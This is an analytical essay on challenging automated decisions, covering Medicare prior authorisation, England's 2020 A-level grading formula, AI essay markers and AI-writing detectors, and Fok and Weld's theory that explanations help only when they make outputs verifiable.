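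Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has long had much less of this kind of review. Potter reports that it handled fewer than 400,000 requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023, while Medicare Advantage plans handled nearly 50 million. The government set up a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) to bring AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, from January 2026 to the end of 2031. It covers a short list of services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds and some implanted nerve stimulators.

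Under WISeR, private companies use AI to help screen requests, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. The clinician's review protects patients only if she has time to read the records and nothing to lose by approving the request. Patients can't tell from a refusal letter whether these conditions are met, so the government would have to publish how long the reviews take and how often clinicians overrule the software.

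### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

The 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. For every 100,000 refusals, that is about 180 reversals on the lawsuit's figures, assuming one refusal per patient, and roughly 9,600 or more on Potter's.

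| Per 100,000 refusals | nH Predict, as alleged | All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | about 12,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | more than 9,600 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | about 88,000 |

The evidence behind the "90 per cent error rate" is therefore 180 reversals in 100,000 refusals. The 99,800 untested refusals might nearly all have been wrong, or nearly all right. The Medicare Advantage figures are more informative, but they leave 88 per cent of refusals untested. They also cover all kinds of requests for advance approval, whereas Lokken's insurer ended a stay that had already begun.

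The refusals that people appeal are unlikely to be typical. A family is more likely to appeal if the patient's doctor thinks the insurer is plainly wrong and will write a letter. That would push the reversal rate on appeal well above the error rate for all refusals. But many patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can, so a low appeal rate isn't evidence that the refusals were sound.

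A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and then sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer was right to refuse based on the records it had. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because defending it would cost more than the treatment. But a system that reverses four out of five appealed refusals has a fault somewhere, even if it is in how the system collects records.

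To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage refusals from June 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients could still win 80 per cent of appeals, because most refusals may never be appealed. If patients appeal 12 per cent of refusals and win 80 per cent of those appeals, insurers reverse just under 10 per cent of all refusals.

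## School-leavers graded by formula in England in 2020

A published coverage rule helps a Medicare patient challenge a refusal because it concerns her own condition and care. In August 2020, school-leavers in England could read the full method used to set their exam grades, but for most of them it relied mainly on other people's results.

In March, the government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. They included A levels, which most university applicants in England take at 18, with grades from A* down to E and a U for a fail. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a statistical formula to replace the exams, and the exam boards ran it. The formula involved no machine learning, and a school with the right data could have done most of the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Ofqual published the full method on results day, 13 August, in a report of more than 300 pages,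 *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

### From a ranking to a grade

Teachers decided which grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils within each grade. The exam boards joined these rankings into one list for the whole school. They then used the list and ignored the teachers' grades, except in smaller classes.

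The formula set how many of a school's pupils would get each grade in a subject. For any grade, the predicted share who would get that grade or better was

P = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who had reached that grade in the previous three years. The terms q and p allow for a stronger or weaker class, judged by its average results at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16. The boards sorted past pupils across the country into ten bands by GCSE average and worked out how each band had done at A level. In Ofqual's example, 36.1 per cent of the top band had got an A* in the subject, and 9.2 per cent of the next band. Applying those rates to the 2020 class gives q, and applying them to the school's earlier pupils gives p. The boards also worked out the fraction of pupils whose GCSE results they could find, once for the 2020 class and once for the earlier pupils, and r is the lower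 of the two. If they could find none, r is 0 and the formula gives the 2020 class the same share of each grade as the school's earlier pupils.

Suppose 8 of a school's last 80 history pupils got an A*, so C is 10 per cent. The national rates predict 14 per cent A*s for this year's class and 12 per cent for the earlier pupils, and r is 1. Then P = 10 + (14 − 12) = 12 per cent, which is three A*s in a class of 25. The three pupils ranked highest get them, and the pupil ranked fourth can't get one, however good her work was.

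The formula could also force a pupil to fail. At the school in Ofqual's worked example, 4 of 89 earlier pupils had got a U (a fail), and the formula predicted that 96.9 per cent of the 2020 class of 35 would pass. The other 3.1 per cent came to about one pupil, so the pupil ranked last got a U, whatever grade their teachers had given them.

This leaves out a later step, in which the boards gave each pupil a notional mark to show how close she was to the next grade, then moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction. An A* started at 600 on this scale. If the history class had five As below its three A*s, the fourth-ranked pupil would have a notional mark of 590. She could still get an A* if the boards lowered the boundary by ten marks, but that would depend on results across the country, not on anything she had written.

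### Smaller classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, where one strong pupil changes the share of A*s by 25 percentage points. Ofqual therefore combined the number of pupils in 2020, n, with the number in the earlier years, m, into a single measure of size, their harmonic mean:

H = 2 / (1/n + 1/m)

If H was below 5, the boards used the teachers' grades unchanged. If it was above 15, they used only the formula to set the school's grades. For values in between, they blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10.

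| Pupils in 2020 | Pupils in the previous three years | H | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 25 | 80 | 38.1 | 0% |

FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) explains that teachers' grades were generous on the whole and raised results through these small classes. In German, almost 70 per cent of schools had few enough students for the teachers' grades to stand, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, only about 8 per cent of schools had so few students, and the share rose by half a percentage point.

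The share of A and A* grades also rose by about a tenth at independent schools (from 43.9 to 48.6 per cent) and at comprehensives (from 19.8 to 21.8 per cent). Many people took the larger rise in percentage points at independent schools, 4.7 against 2.0, as a sign that the formula favoured fee-paying pupils, but those schools started from a much higher level. Sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups, have a stronger complaint, because their share rose only from 20.5 to 20.8 per cent.

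Ofqual could have offset the generous grading of small classes by lowering everyone else's grades. It decided against this because it would have disadvantaged pupils in larger classes. That was reasonable, but it meant two equally good pupils could get different grades because one had more classmates.

### The case for overruling teachers

If the boards had simply used the teachers' grades, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. This is fair for any one pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, so the predicted grades are too high overall.

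Schools also differed in how generously they graded, and there was no time to train teachers to a common standard. A pupil with a strict teacher could have lost a university place to a pupil who was no better but had a lenient one. Ofqual's *Privacy impact statement* (2020) gives this as a reason for using a model.

Research from ordinary years supported relying on teachers' rankings. About half of teachers' predicted grades are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. Teachers are better at putting pupils in order, and their estimates correlate with actual grades at 0.76 to 0.85. However, a correlation of 0.8 still allows many mistakes between neighbours in a ranking, and under this formula a pupil ranked one place lower could get a lower grade.

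Ofqual had also wanted a method that was easy to explain, though it gave this a lower priority than its other aims. It compared 11 models and chose a simple one that people could follow and that was nearly as accurate as the best. In biology, for example, the chosen model predicted 65.7 per cent of grades exactly, and the best one 66.4 per cent. In French the figures were 50.0 and 52.2 per cent.

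The formula gave no credit to schools whose results had been improving, because few schools improve steadily. In a study of GCSE results, only 0.8 per cent of schools had beaten the national change in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends made sense for most schools, but it disadvantaged pupils at the few that really were improving.

### How accurate it was

Ofqual tested the formula by predicting the 2019 grades, which it could compare with the real ones.

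| Subject | Exactly right | Right to within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics, about 33,000 of the 83,898 pupils in the test would have received the wrong grade, some too high and some too low. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which gave the formula an advantage it wouldn't have in 2020. Even with this perfect ranking, the formula misgraded about a third of history pupils, because a school's results vary from year to year. But the test left out the special treatment of small classes, so it probably understates accuracy in subjects like Italian.

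Ofqual argued that these figures were broadly comparable with the consistency of ordinary marking, since examiners also disagree about grades. In a normal year, a pupil who doubts her mark can have her exam paper reviewed, but in 2020 there were no exam papers to review.

The boards lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000. They left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most reductions were of one grade, but about 25,000 were of two or more. Teachers usually overestimate about a third of their pupils, so a lowered grade isn't evidence of a mistake, but nobody could tell whether the formula had lowered the right grades.

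### What a pupil could check

Ofqual published every equation, unlike SafeRent, which kept its weights secret. Yet a pupil with a disappointing grade was not much better off than Mary Louis, because publishing a method doesn't explain an individual result. On results day the fourth pupil in the history class got only her grade, when she needed an explanation more like "Your teachers ranked you fourth out of 25, and the formula allowed your school three A*s."

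She couldn't check the inputs, starting with her own place in the ranking. Ofqual had told schools not to disclose their judgements to pupils or parents, so that teachers could make them without pressure. That made sense before results day but much less afterwards. After results day she could use data-protection law to ask for her ranking and her teachers' grade, but the reply could take a month, and universities were filling places within days. She would also have needed the school's past results and the GCSE averages of her classmates and the earlier pupils. The school couldn't simply give her other people's marks, so it was far better placed than she was to look for errors.

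With all of those figures, anyone reasonably good at maths could have checked whether the boards had followed the rule, at least up to the national adjustment. Ofqual's worked example, for instance, gives the school's past share of grades at A or above as 19.1 per cent in one place and 19.7 per cent in another. The first is right, since 17 of the 89 pupils had reached an A. The error wouldn't have changed any pupil's grade, but readers can spot it because the example includes the numbers as well as the equations, whereas the pupil had only the equations for her own class.

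No explanation could have shown her whether the grade matched what she would have scored in the exam. Ofqual acknowledged this about pupils who thought they would have done better, saying, "We will never know." Her essays and mock exams could affect her grade only through her teachers' opinion of where she stood in the class.

A counterfactual explanation shows this. If two more of the school's 80 earlier pupils had got an A*, C would have been 12.5 per cent and P 14.5 per cent. The class would have had four A*s, and she would have got one of them. This explanation is faithful to the main formula. She can't use it to improve her grade, but it gives her a strong reason to object to being graded this way.

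She could take the exam in the autumn or the following summer. The result would reflect what she could do after months away from the classroom, and it might come too late for the university place she wanted.

### Grounds for appeal

A pupil couldn't appeal directly, so her school had to appeal for her. It could argue that the exam board had used the wrong data or made a procedural error. It could also argue that its past results were a poor guide because the school had changed substantially, for example if a boys' school had started admitting girls. It couldn't appeal on the grounds that a pupil deserved a better grade than her teachers' ranking had given her.

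These grounds covered mistakes in the inputs and in applying the rule, but not most pupils' complaint that the grade didn't reflect their ability. Just before results day, the government promised that schools could also appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published the conditions for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Mock results would have provided some evidence of a pupil's own work, though schools had run their mocks in very different ways.

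### Whether anyone had decided the grades

The European Union's data-protection rules, including the restrictions on solely automated decisions that later helped CK, still applied in the UK in 2020. If the grades were solely automated decisions, pupils had a strong claim to have a person reconsider them. Ofqual said they weren't, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in London, disagreed and threatened legal action with the support of Foxglove, a campaign group.

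The argument that the decision was automated seems the better one for pupils in larger classes, though it fails for the smallest classes, where the teachers' own grades stood. Ofqual had a point, because a teacher who ranks a pupil fourth has made a judgement about that pupil, which is more human involvement than CK got from her phone company. But the teachers ranked their pupils without knowing where the grade boundaries would fall, and they could not change the result. The boards checked the standardised grades before issuing them, according to the privacy statement, but checking that a calculation ran properly is different from asking whether the fourth pupil deserved an A*.

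The government and Ofqual abandoned the formula on 17 August, four days after results day, so no court settled the question. Each pupil received the higher of her teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). As a result, at least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were an A or A*, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019.

The reversal brought back the unevenness between schools that the formula was meant to remove. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found that grades had risen slightly more at independent schools than elsewhere, and that teachers had been marginally more generous to small groups. Pupils whose teachers had underestimated them gained nothing from the change and still couldn't appeal against their teachers' academic judgement.

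## Students given machine marks or accused by AI detectors

The pupils graded by formula in 2020 had no exam paper to point to when they disagreed with the result. When a machine marks an essay, the student can at least compare the essay with the reasons for the mark. The essay is much less help if a detector flags it as AI-written, because nothing in it proves who wrote it.

### Explaining a disappointing grade

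*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested three levels of detail in explaining a grade to 103 people in a large online course who had marked one another's essays. The software combined each person's peer grades and adjusted them because some markers are harsher or less reliable than others. Kizilcec randomly assigned 39 people to read only that the grade came from their peers. Another 34 read that a statistical procedure had corrected for their markers' bias and accuracy. The other 30 read the same explanation and also saw each peer's original grade and the adjustments.

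Students had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received. All the students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table gives the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What people saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
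|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and the peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the procedure eliminated the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but adding the grades brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for moderate transparency, and suggests that the extra figures confused students or reminded them of the disappointing result.

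That advice is sensible only if the aim is to keep people's trust. The group that trusted least was the only one given an explanation it could check. A student who sees that her peers gave her 9, 8 and 3 has a good reason to ask about the 3, and it would be odd to count her suspicion as a failure. Kizilcec didn't test whether the grades were right, so we can't tell which level of trust was justified. In an earlier online course, only 66 per cent of the peers' median grades were within 10 per cent of the instructor's, so some of the disappointed students may well have been right to doubt their grades.

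In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested two explanations of essay-marking software, a written account of how the system worked in general and a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially the gap between it and the grade the student had expected. Both explanations described the whole system, so neither could show why a student's own essay had lost marks.

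### Trust in language-model markers

Most of the newer experiments also measure what students think of the marker. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 mark short descriptions of computer code by students on an introductory programming course. All the students got written feedback, and 81 of them, chosen at random, also learned more about the marker, including its accuracy on each question and how many past answers the researchers had tested it on. The researchers also told these students that the marker was occasionally wrong and that they could try rewording a rejected answer. The other 74 knew only that an AI was marking their work.

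The informed students rated the marker as more accurate, at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59, but they were no more willing to have it mark a real test. The accuracy figures may have seemed more precise than they were, since the researchers aimed for at least 80 per cent accuracy on at least 20 past answers. A marker that gets 16 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58 to 92 per cent.

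*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a 2026 conference paper, reports in its abstract that telling people about SHAP, an explanation method based on Shapley values, raised their stated trust in a language model's essay scores. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* compared AI and teacher feedback by how well students revised their essays and how motivated they felt. Trust, revision quality and motivation are reasonable things to measure, but all three can improve while wrong marks go unnoticed.

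### Whether anyone notices a wrong mark

An older study, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), measured this directly. It gave students on a similar programming course some questions that the software always marked right and others that it always marked wrong, whatever they wrote. The students also saw model answers to compare with their own. Some did the exercise in an interview and others in an online survey.

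| Marking mistake | Noticed in interviews | Reported in survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer marked right | 16 of 50 (32%) | 2 of 52 (4%) |
| Right answer marked wrong | 29 of 37 (78%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The survey figures are probably too low, because 17 of the 36 students admitted not reporting every mistake they noticed. Even so, students were far worse at spotting mistakes in their favour. In the survey, half of the students whose wrong answers the software marked right spent less than seven seconds on the feedback. They also learned less, getting a similar question right only 10 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 32 per cent for students whose wrong answers the software had marked wrong.

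The marker in that study was a simple statistical model that marked answers only as right or wrong. Current language models can also give reasons, which are often good. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 mark 60 handwritten computer graphics exams in a mixture of Arabic and English. On the 20 papers used to measure agreement, its totals differed from the teacher's by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. Its reasons for deducting marks were accurate 92.8 per cent of the time. Its recurring mistakes included giving credit for answers that used the right keywords without showing understanding, and looking at the wrong part of a drawing.

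AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human marker, so another teacher might have disagreed with both AlGhamdi and the machine. About one in 14 of the machine's reasons was wrong, and the study measured whether an expert could find them. Students may be much worse at this, since a student who has lost marks for misunderstanding a topic isn't in a strong position to tell which reasons are wrong.

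Some marking mistakes are easy to catch. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a language model that rejected "0.30 Euro" because the expected answer was 30 cents. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI deducted points from an entirely correct answer because the student had supposedly assigned two correct values to the wrong hydrogen atoms. A chemist could refute that reason because it was specific. The AI also gave points for completely wrong answers, and the paper notes that students seldom complain about those.

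Teachers are supposed to catch marking errors that students miss, and *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether they do. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and were told that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8, and for others only one was right, so it was 2.

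Although the mark was very easy to check, teachers didn't fully correct it. When the fair mark was 8, the final marks of teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 were an average of 1.4 points away from 8, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label made the remaining error about 22 per cent larger. The label made no significant difference when the 5 was too generous. Some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved different weights, but that wouldn't explain why the label mattered.

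So a harsh machine mark may remain after a teacher's review unless the student objects. Students may find it easier to object to a machine's mark than to a teacher's. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher who built one writes that students challenge its marks much more readily than they would challenge the teacher's own. A few had lost points because a screenshot cut off part of their work or the writing was too faint, and they got the points back.

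### A mark that a student can check

Students can check a mark if it comes with the criterion, the passage the marker applied it to, and the points given or withheld. In this invented example, a language model has given a short history essay 6 out of 10.

| Criterion | Passage | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear argument | Paragraph 1, "canals mattered more than railways before 1840" | 4 of 4 | The claim is specific, and the essay defends it |
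| Uses two sources from the period | Paragraph 3, a canal company's accounts | 2 of 4 | There is only one such source |
| Considers an opposing view | None found | 0 of 2 | The essay ignores the case for railways |

Suppose the student had also quoted a mill owner's letter from 1838 in paragraph 5. She could point to it and ask for the two missing points, and her teacher could confirm the mistake in a minute. If the feedback had been "good argument, but use more evidence", she would have had to guess what the marker had missed.

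When software marks handwritten work, the student should also see how it read her answer. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) has a language model explain each deduction and locate it in a typed transcription of the student's solution. A second model marks the work again, ignoring any mistakes that came from misreading the handwriting. A student who can see the transcription can tell at once if the software read her 7 as a 1.

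The student can also check whether the marking followed some of the rules. In the chemistry exam, the AI gave some answers negative totals although the marking scheme set a minimum of zero, and anyone with the scheme could have pointed this out. But she can't use a table to settle whether her argument deserved three points or four. That takes a second marker's judgement, and two good markers may disagree.

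As with a single diagnosis, a student can use the reasons even if they don't reflect how the model chose the mark, since the letter in paragraph 5 earns the points regardless. But if the model marked down essays for unusual grammar and gave problems with their sources as the reason, the university would have to compare machine and human marks across many students to notice.

This much detail also takes time to read. *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (2026), by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, describes a prototype that gives a written reason for its score on each criterion and makes the teacher accept or edit every score. Four of the seven teaching assistants who saw it worried about the workload. One said of the scores for language and referencing style, "You can almost blindly accept it." Those who felt this way didn't change their minds when they learned that the AI agreed with human markers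 less often on language than on content.

Students seem to have the same intuition. *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* found that most thought AI scored grammar, mechanics and organisation accurately but doubted that it could judge creative work. If the prototype's figures hold elsewhere, students and teachers may be checking AI scores least where checking is most needed. One of the teaching assistants suggested that the teacher mark first and see the AI's score afterwards, which would stop teachers from blindly accepting it but save less time.

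Complaints from students also won't correct marks that are too high. AlGhamdi found that Claude's totals were 0.68 marks too high on average. It would therefore be better for teachers to re-mark a random sample as well as the contested papers.

### What an AI-writing detector reports

Most AI-writing detectors are models trained on large collections of human and machine text. They look for statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is given the words before it, and score the whole document or each sentence. A score of 80% may mean that the software estimates an 80% probability that AI wrote the essay, or that it classifies 80% of the text as machine-written. Turnitin, which many universities use, reports the share of text.

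Detectors often highlight the suspicious sentences too. This is even less useful than a heat map, which at least shows a doctor something she can examine. The teacher sees an ordinary sentence, such as "The Industrial Revolution had a profound impact on society", which a student or a machine could equally well have written. The student knows whether she wrote it, but the highlighting doesn't help her prove it.

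Plagiarism software is much easier to check than an AI detector, because it shows the matching passage from a book or website. The teacher can compare that passage with the essay, and the student can point to the footnote where she cited the source. An AI detector has no original text to show, and running the essay through a second detector doesn't solve the problem, since both may have learned the same patterns and may make the same mistakes.

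### How many flagged students are innocent

Suppose 1,000 students submit essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 80 per cent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written by the student | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 students the detector flags, 18 are innocent, or about 18 per cent. Those 18 are 2 per cent of all the honest students, who outnumber the cheats nine to one. A teacher who hears that the detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest work might mistakenly assume that a flagged student is 98 per cent certain to have cheated.

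The share of accused students who are innocent depends heavily on how common cheating is. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the accused would be innocent. If the detector's mistakes were independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays during her degree would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false flag. They probably aren't independent, and a student whose natural style resembles a machine's could be flagged repeatedly.

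AI detectors have improved considerably. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium-length and long passages. It was also the only one that could limit wrongly flagging human writing to 0.5 per cent of cases without missing much more AI text. The open-source detector was too inaccurate for serious use.

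With a false-flag rate of 0.5 per cent, the detector in the table would wrongly flag four or five students instead of 18, and about one in 20 of those it flagged would be innocent. That is a great improvement, but still far too many if the flag is the only evidence. Jabarian and Imas used texts such as news articles, reviews and novels, and a detector could do worse on essays by nervous first-year students who have learned to write in a formula. A university could check this fairly easily by running its detector on essays that its own students submitted before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since practically every flag would be a mistake.

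### A dispute at Australian Catholic University

In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. One accused student, in her final year of nursing, was applying for graduate jobs when the university told her it suspected her of using AI. It took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript showed that the university was withholding her results, and she believed this had contributed to her not getting a job.

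The university used Turnitin's AI detector and asked accused students for material such as handwritten notes and internet search histories, which left them to prove that they had done their own work. It told the ABC that the number of cases was substantially overstated, but also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including any based only on the detector's report. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

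The dismissals don't show that the detector was wrong a quarter of the time, because some of the students who were cleared may have used AI without leaving enough evidence, and some of those found guilty may have been honest but unable to prove it. But the nursing student's case shows that an accusation can do lasting damage even when the university eventually reaches the right answer.

### Evidence from outside the detector

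Drafts, version history and an oral discussion can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. Word processors such as Google Docs save earlier versions of a document, so a teacher can see whether an essay was written over several days or appeared all at once.

| Evidence | What supports the student | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | Ideas that develop, mistakes she later fixed | AI can produce drafts too, and honest students throw theirs away |
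| Version history | Hours of typing, deleting and moving text | A cheat can retype an AI essay, and an honest student may paste in work from another file |
| Oral discussion | She can explain her argument and why she chose her sources | A cheat can study the essay, and an honest student may be nervous or have forgotten it |

None of this is conclusive, but it can change the probabilities a lot. In the earlier example, 18 of the 98 flagged students were innocent. Suppose that 90 per cent of innocent students can discuss their essay well, and so can 40 per cent of those who used AI. About 16 innocent students and 32 who used AI would pass, so a student who did well would still be more likely than not to have used AI. Now suppose that, among those who passed, 80 per cent of the innocent students and 10 per cent of the others also have a convincing version history. That leaves 13 innocent students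 and about three who used AI, so a student with both kinds of evidence is about 80 per cent likely to be innocent.

These percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that honest students who speak well are no more likely than other honest students to have a good version history. Still, it shows why a university shouldn't rely on a single test. The university should also be careful about treating missing evidence as a sign of guilt, especially if it never told students to keep their drafts. If it wants to use version histories, it should tell students when it sets the essay.

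### Using a flag to start an inquiry

The best argument for detectors is that teachers do badly without them. In a University of Reading study published in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers missed 94 per cent of these answers. A teacher who relies on instinct may also suspect the wrong people, such as a quiet student who suddenly writes a good essay.

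A flag can help a teacher decide which essays to look at first. In the example, it raises the chance that AI wrote an essay from 10 per cent to 82 per cent. Talking to each of the 98 flagged students for 20 minutes would take about 33 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000 students. Huang and Grote's standard for contesting a decision also suits accusations, because a teacher needs much less evidence to question a student than to punish one.

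A teacher who has seen a score of "92% AI" before the discussion may take any hesitation as a sign of guilt. The Greek teachers left harsh marks too low even with the right answers in front of them, and a detector's score gives a teacher much less to check. A university could reduce this risk by having someone who hasn't seen the score hold the discussion. It could also invite a few unflagged students at random, so that being invited doesn't imply an accusation and the interviewer can hear how honest students talk about their own essays.

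## Whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

If marking software wrongly tells a student that her history essay uses only one source from the period, she can point to a second, but if a detector highlights a sentence as machine-written, she has nothing to point to. This difference is central to Fok and Weld's theory of when explanations improve decisions (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept an output only if it makes the output easier to verify. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation is faithful.

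One measure of success is complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. Improving only on the person's own performance is easier, because she can do it by accepting every output from a system that is more accurate than she is. To do better than the system as well, she must tell at least some of the right outputs from the wrong ones.

### A route through a maze

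Suppose software reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only that answer must solve the maze herself, take the answer on trust or ignore it. If the software also draws the route, she can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of computer science problems that can take a very long time to solve but are quick to check. For example, it can be very hard to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

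Checking the software's route can confirm that a maze has a way through, but can't rule one out. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, though the maze may have another. The person then has to search for one herself, but only in mazes where the software's route failed.

Even an inaccurate system can help people who can tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Avery, who is right 80 per cent of the time without help, accepts the correct answers, works out the rest alone and scores 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent. Blake, who is right half the time without help, does the same and scores 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 per cent.

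The benefit disappears if the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. The software names an exit and draws a route to it. A person can see that the route is open, but she can't tell whether the exit is the nearest because she has no routes to the other two for comparison. Fok and Weld expect that this explanation wouldn't produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. They didn't test either prediction, and the second depends on the maze. If the maze has loops, the software may have drawn an unnecessarily long route to one of the exits, and the person would have to look for a shorter one herself. Reasons for a single diagnosis can have the same gap, since they may not show how well another diagnosis would fit.

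The same kind of explanation can also help people check one answer but not another. For example, when software is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in an encyclopedia entry that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer in seconds. But when software is asked whether a film review is positive, it might wrongly answer that it is and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, even though the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. To tell whether the praise outweighs the rest, the reader has to read the whole review and answer the question herself.

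### The record of 29 results

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from published experiments, each for a particular task.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but also without the explanation |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The 21 failures include predictions of income, reoffending and apartment prices, mostly explained with feature attributions. In the three middle-row results, people did well with explanations, but also with only the system's answers and confidence scores. The five successes involved a trivia quiz, questions answerable from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions whose answers people could discuss with the AI.

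The pattern fits the theory perfectly, which is a reason for some caution. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably after reading the results, and they could easily have classified a borderline case differently. All five successes also came from puzzles or questions with a definite answer, so the type of task may matter more than the explanation. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they think most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever explanation people get.

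### Good reasons for wrong answers

Fok and Weld give two reasons why people seldom catch wrong outputs by reading the explanations. First, an output can be "plausible but wrong", like the verdict on the film review. Second, even when the explanation looks wrong, people may not act on it, as with the clinicians who followed a pneumonia model that highlighted bones.

An output can also be "right for the wrong reason", since a patient may have pneumonia even if the model diagnosed it from her bones. A doctor who rejects the output because of its explanation could miss the disease. A more careful doctor will read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time. If half of the outputs with absurd explanations are right, a doctor who rejects them all will be right no more often than one who accepts them all.

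Nobody can yet check some predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay over the next five years or whether a defendant will reoffend. The outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened, such as a redundancy or an illness, so no explanation can show today whether the prediction is right. A lender can still check the borrower's salary and debts, but of two borrowers with identical files, one may repay and the other may not.

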